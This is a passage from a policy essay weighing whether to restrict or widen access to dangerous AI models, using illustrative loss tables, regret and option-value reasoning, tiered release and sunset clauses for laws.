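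Suppose officials consider any loss above 65 intolerable. In the loss table, restricting access exceeds that limit if seizing power is easy, and spreading access exceeds it if attack is easy. A mixed policy might have several independent bodies share access to the most dangerous models and have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. If its loss were 60 when attack is easy and 45 when seizing power is easy, it would stay under the limit in both cases. It would also have the smallest worst loss, the smallest maximum regret (25), and the lowest expected loss for any q between about 38% and 82%. People who strongly disagree about q could still agree on the policy.

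The mixed policy does best here because its invented losses are favourable, and a real compromise might combine the faults of both originals. The result also depends on the limit, since no option would pass in both columns if officials tolerated a loss of only 55. Analysts also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to test, which is hard without at least a rough idea of their probabilities. Commey's model of release policies had a similar weakness, because the share of cases in which each policy was best changed with the range of inputs.

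Two essays from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University recommend a policy of this kind. *AI as Normal Technology* favours reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warns that drastic interventions could make things much worse. Its follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that efforts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Resilience measures such as strengthening hospitals and patching software would also do little to prevent a coup.

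### Choices that can be undone

Officials can change a reversible policy when they learn more, an advantage that economists call option value and that the loss table doesn't include. Suppose officials restrict access for a year, which adds 5 million death-equivalents to the loss in either case, and then learn for certain whether attack or seizing power is easy. If attack is easy, they keep the restriction and lose 55 million in total. If seizing power is easy, they spread access and lose 25 million. With equal odds, the expected loss is 40 million, compared with 60 million for spreading access immediately and 70 million for restricting it permanently.

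Spreading access first would not give them the same opportunity, because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety testing, and trained a version to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, people have since published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

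*Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in tiers, with wider access for models shown to be safe in context. A developer can move a model to a wider tier, but can't move it back after publishing the weights. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* mentions a related approach, a plan that sets dates for reconsidering each action as conditions change.

But the value of waiting depends on whether the people who gain control during the restriction will give it up. Suppose they might refuse to spread access even when the evidence favours it, which would raise the loss from 25 to 95. If the chance of such a refusal is above 57%, spreading access immediately has the lower expected loss. They are most likely to refuse when seizing power is easy, which is also when refusal does the most harm.

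The option can also expire. If open models catch up with a restricted one in six months, officials who wait a year will no longer control who has the dangerous ability. A year may also not be enough to learn which danger is greater, since there have not yet been any successful AI-enabled coups or any AI-assisted plagues to study.

Governments sometimes reverse restrictions quickly. Within three weeks, the Commerce Department had lifted the American order that shut off Fable 5. But Anthropic was a powerful company with an obvious interest in getting its product back on the market, and a restriction that benefits the leading companies would have fewer influential opponents. Forethought suggests writing reauthorisation clauses into major laws and treaties, so that they lapse unless renewed. Some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers ended this way in 2020, after Congress had renewed them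 several times over nearly two decades.
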